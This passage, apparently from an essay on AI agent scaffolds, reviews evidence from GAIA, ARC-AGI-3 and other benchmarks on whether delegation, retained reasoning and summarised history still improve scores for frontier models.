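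This is some of the clearest evidence that hand-built delegation still helps fairly strong models, since people wrote the roles and neither model was trained for the new scaffold. It covers only one level of delegation, because sub-agents could not start sub-agents of their own. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, and a model that plans at length before acting might organise the same work without assigned roles.

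In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the prediction that frontier models would depend less on their scaffold, but found the opposite. GAIA consists of assistant tasks that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace compared a simple single agent with two scaffolds that write a plan first. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, excluding runs affected by a software defect, and the weaker Sonnet 4.6's score by 22. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6.

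The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. The simple agent used a different web tool from the planning scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Extended reasoning was off here too, so the planning step may have supplied thinking that Opus would normally do itself.

A strong model can also take over part of the scaffold's job. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compares a scaffold written in code with one in which a model reviews the agent's steps and can change them. On the USPTO benchmark, the reviewing model beat the coded scaffold by 1 point with GPT-5.6 Sol and by 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lost by 1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 12 with the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The small model replaced two thirds of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good. Fixed rules may therefore be most useful for models that are bad at managing an agent's steps, which is consistent with both the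 bitter lesson and the mismanaged geniuses hypothesis.

### What changed between the ARC-AGI-3 setups

The largest reported effects of a scaffold on frontier models come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup | Scaffold in the other setup |
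|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 | Keeps reasoning, summarises history |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | Keeps reasoning, summarises history |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | Adapted for OpenAI's models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 95.5 | Prime Agent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 99.95 | Strands |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The rows for Sol and GPT-6 Astra are not strictly comparable, because Sol played the public games while GPT-6 Astra played a semi-private set.

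OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard setup held Sol back. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score tripled and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

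ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same two changes for Astra. At the highest reasoning effort, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% while the cost fell from about $26,100 to $17,300, so extra computation does not explain the gain. The top score, 99.9%, came from a lower effort setting. Neither change involves sub-agents or a plan for dividing the game, so these results are not evidence for recursion. They do show how badly a scaffold can handicap a model by discarding what it has worked out.

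Prime Agent, an open-source scaffold from Prime Intellect, at least makes recursion available (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, *Prime Agent*, 2026). It builds on the RLM, and each sub-agent is another full copy of Prime Agent. The model can also rewrite its own prompts, skills, memory and sub-agents as it works. Code can still access the model's full history after the scaffold has summarised it.

The 95.5% score is for the whole system, and the interpreter and preserved history could account for much of it, since a longer memory alone helped OpenAI's models so much. Testing Prime Agent without sub-agents would help show how much they contribute. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source kit for building agents, reports 99.95% with the same model, so a high score doesn't require Prime Agent's particular design.

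ARC Prize's official test, which uses a deliberately minimal scaffold, also provides evidence for Sutton's side. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, and the gain came from new models. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra also wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for solutions and kept notes. Previously, a person would have had to build these into the scaffold.

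### A fixed model may already have learned to delegate

OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and summarised history, the same two features that raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores. So Astra scored 62.7% with an unfamiliar scaffold and 99.9% with one much like those it trained in. As far as the published accounts show, nobody trained it specifically for ARC Prize's test, but calling it a fixed model would be misleading because the scaffold and the training had already been matched to each other.

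The same could be true of delegation. Labs disclose little about whether they trained their models to use sub-agents, so an "untrained" Opus or GPT model in a comparison may have been trained extensively on something similar. If it then splits tasks well in a new scaffold, the result could be due to its general intelligence, the scaffold, or that training.

Training can also make a model depend on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. The small losses of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in a generic scaffold, shown in Ramp's data, might mean that these models are strong enough to do without special support, or that Anthropic trained them in many scaffolds, including plain ones. The difference doesn't matter to buyers, but only the first explanation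 supports the view that general ability replaces scaffolds.

Most of these studies also change many things at once. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ in their prompts, tools and context management, and the tasks are mostly short enough for one agent. A better test would be to switch nested delegation on and off for a frontier model, with everything else the same, on tasks that overflow a context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab did something close to this with GPT-5 in 2025, and deeper recursion helped on one of their four tasks. The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from Delegent, where GPT-6.1 Sol delegated more economically with written advice on what to hand over.

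Some of the scaffold may still be necessary however well models learn to manage themselves. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out each step of a scaffold may still be unable to represent the computation that all the steps perform together. The experiments pair a trained model with a search procedure, such as backtracking, and then try to train a second model of the same size to do what the pair does. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning might overcome this limit. Otherwise, a program outside the model has to keep making the calls, even if the model sets the task for each one.
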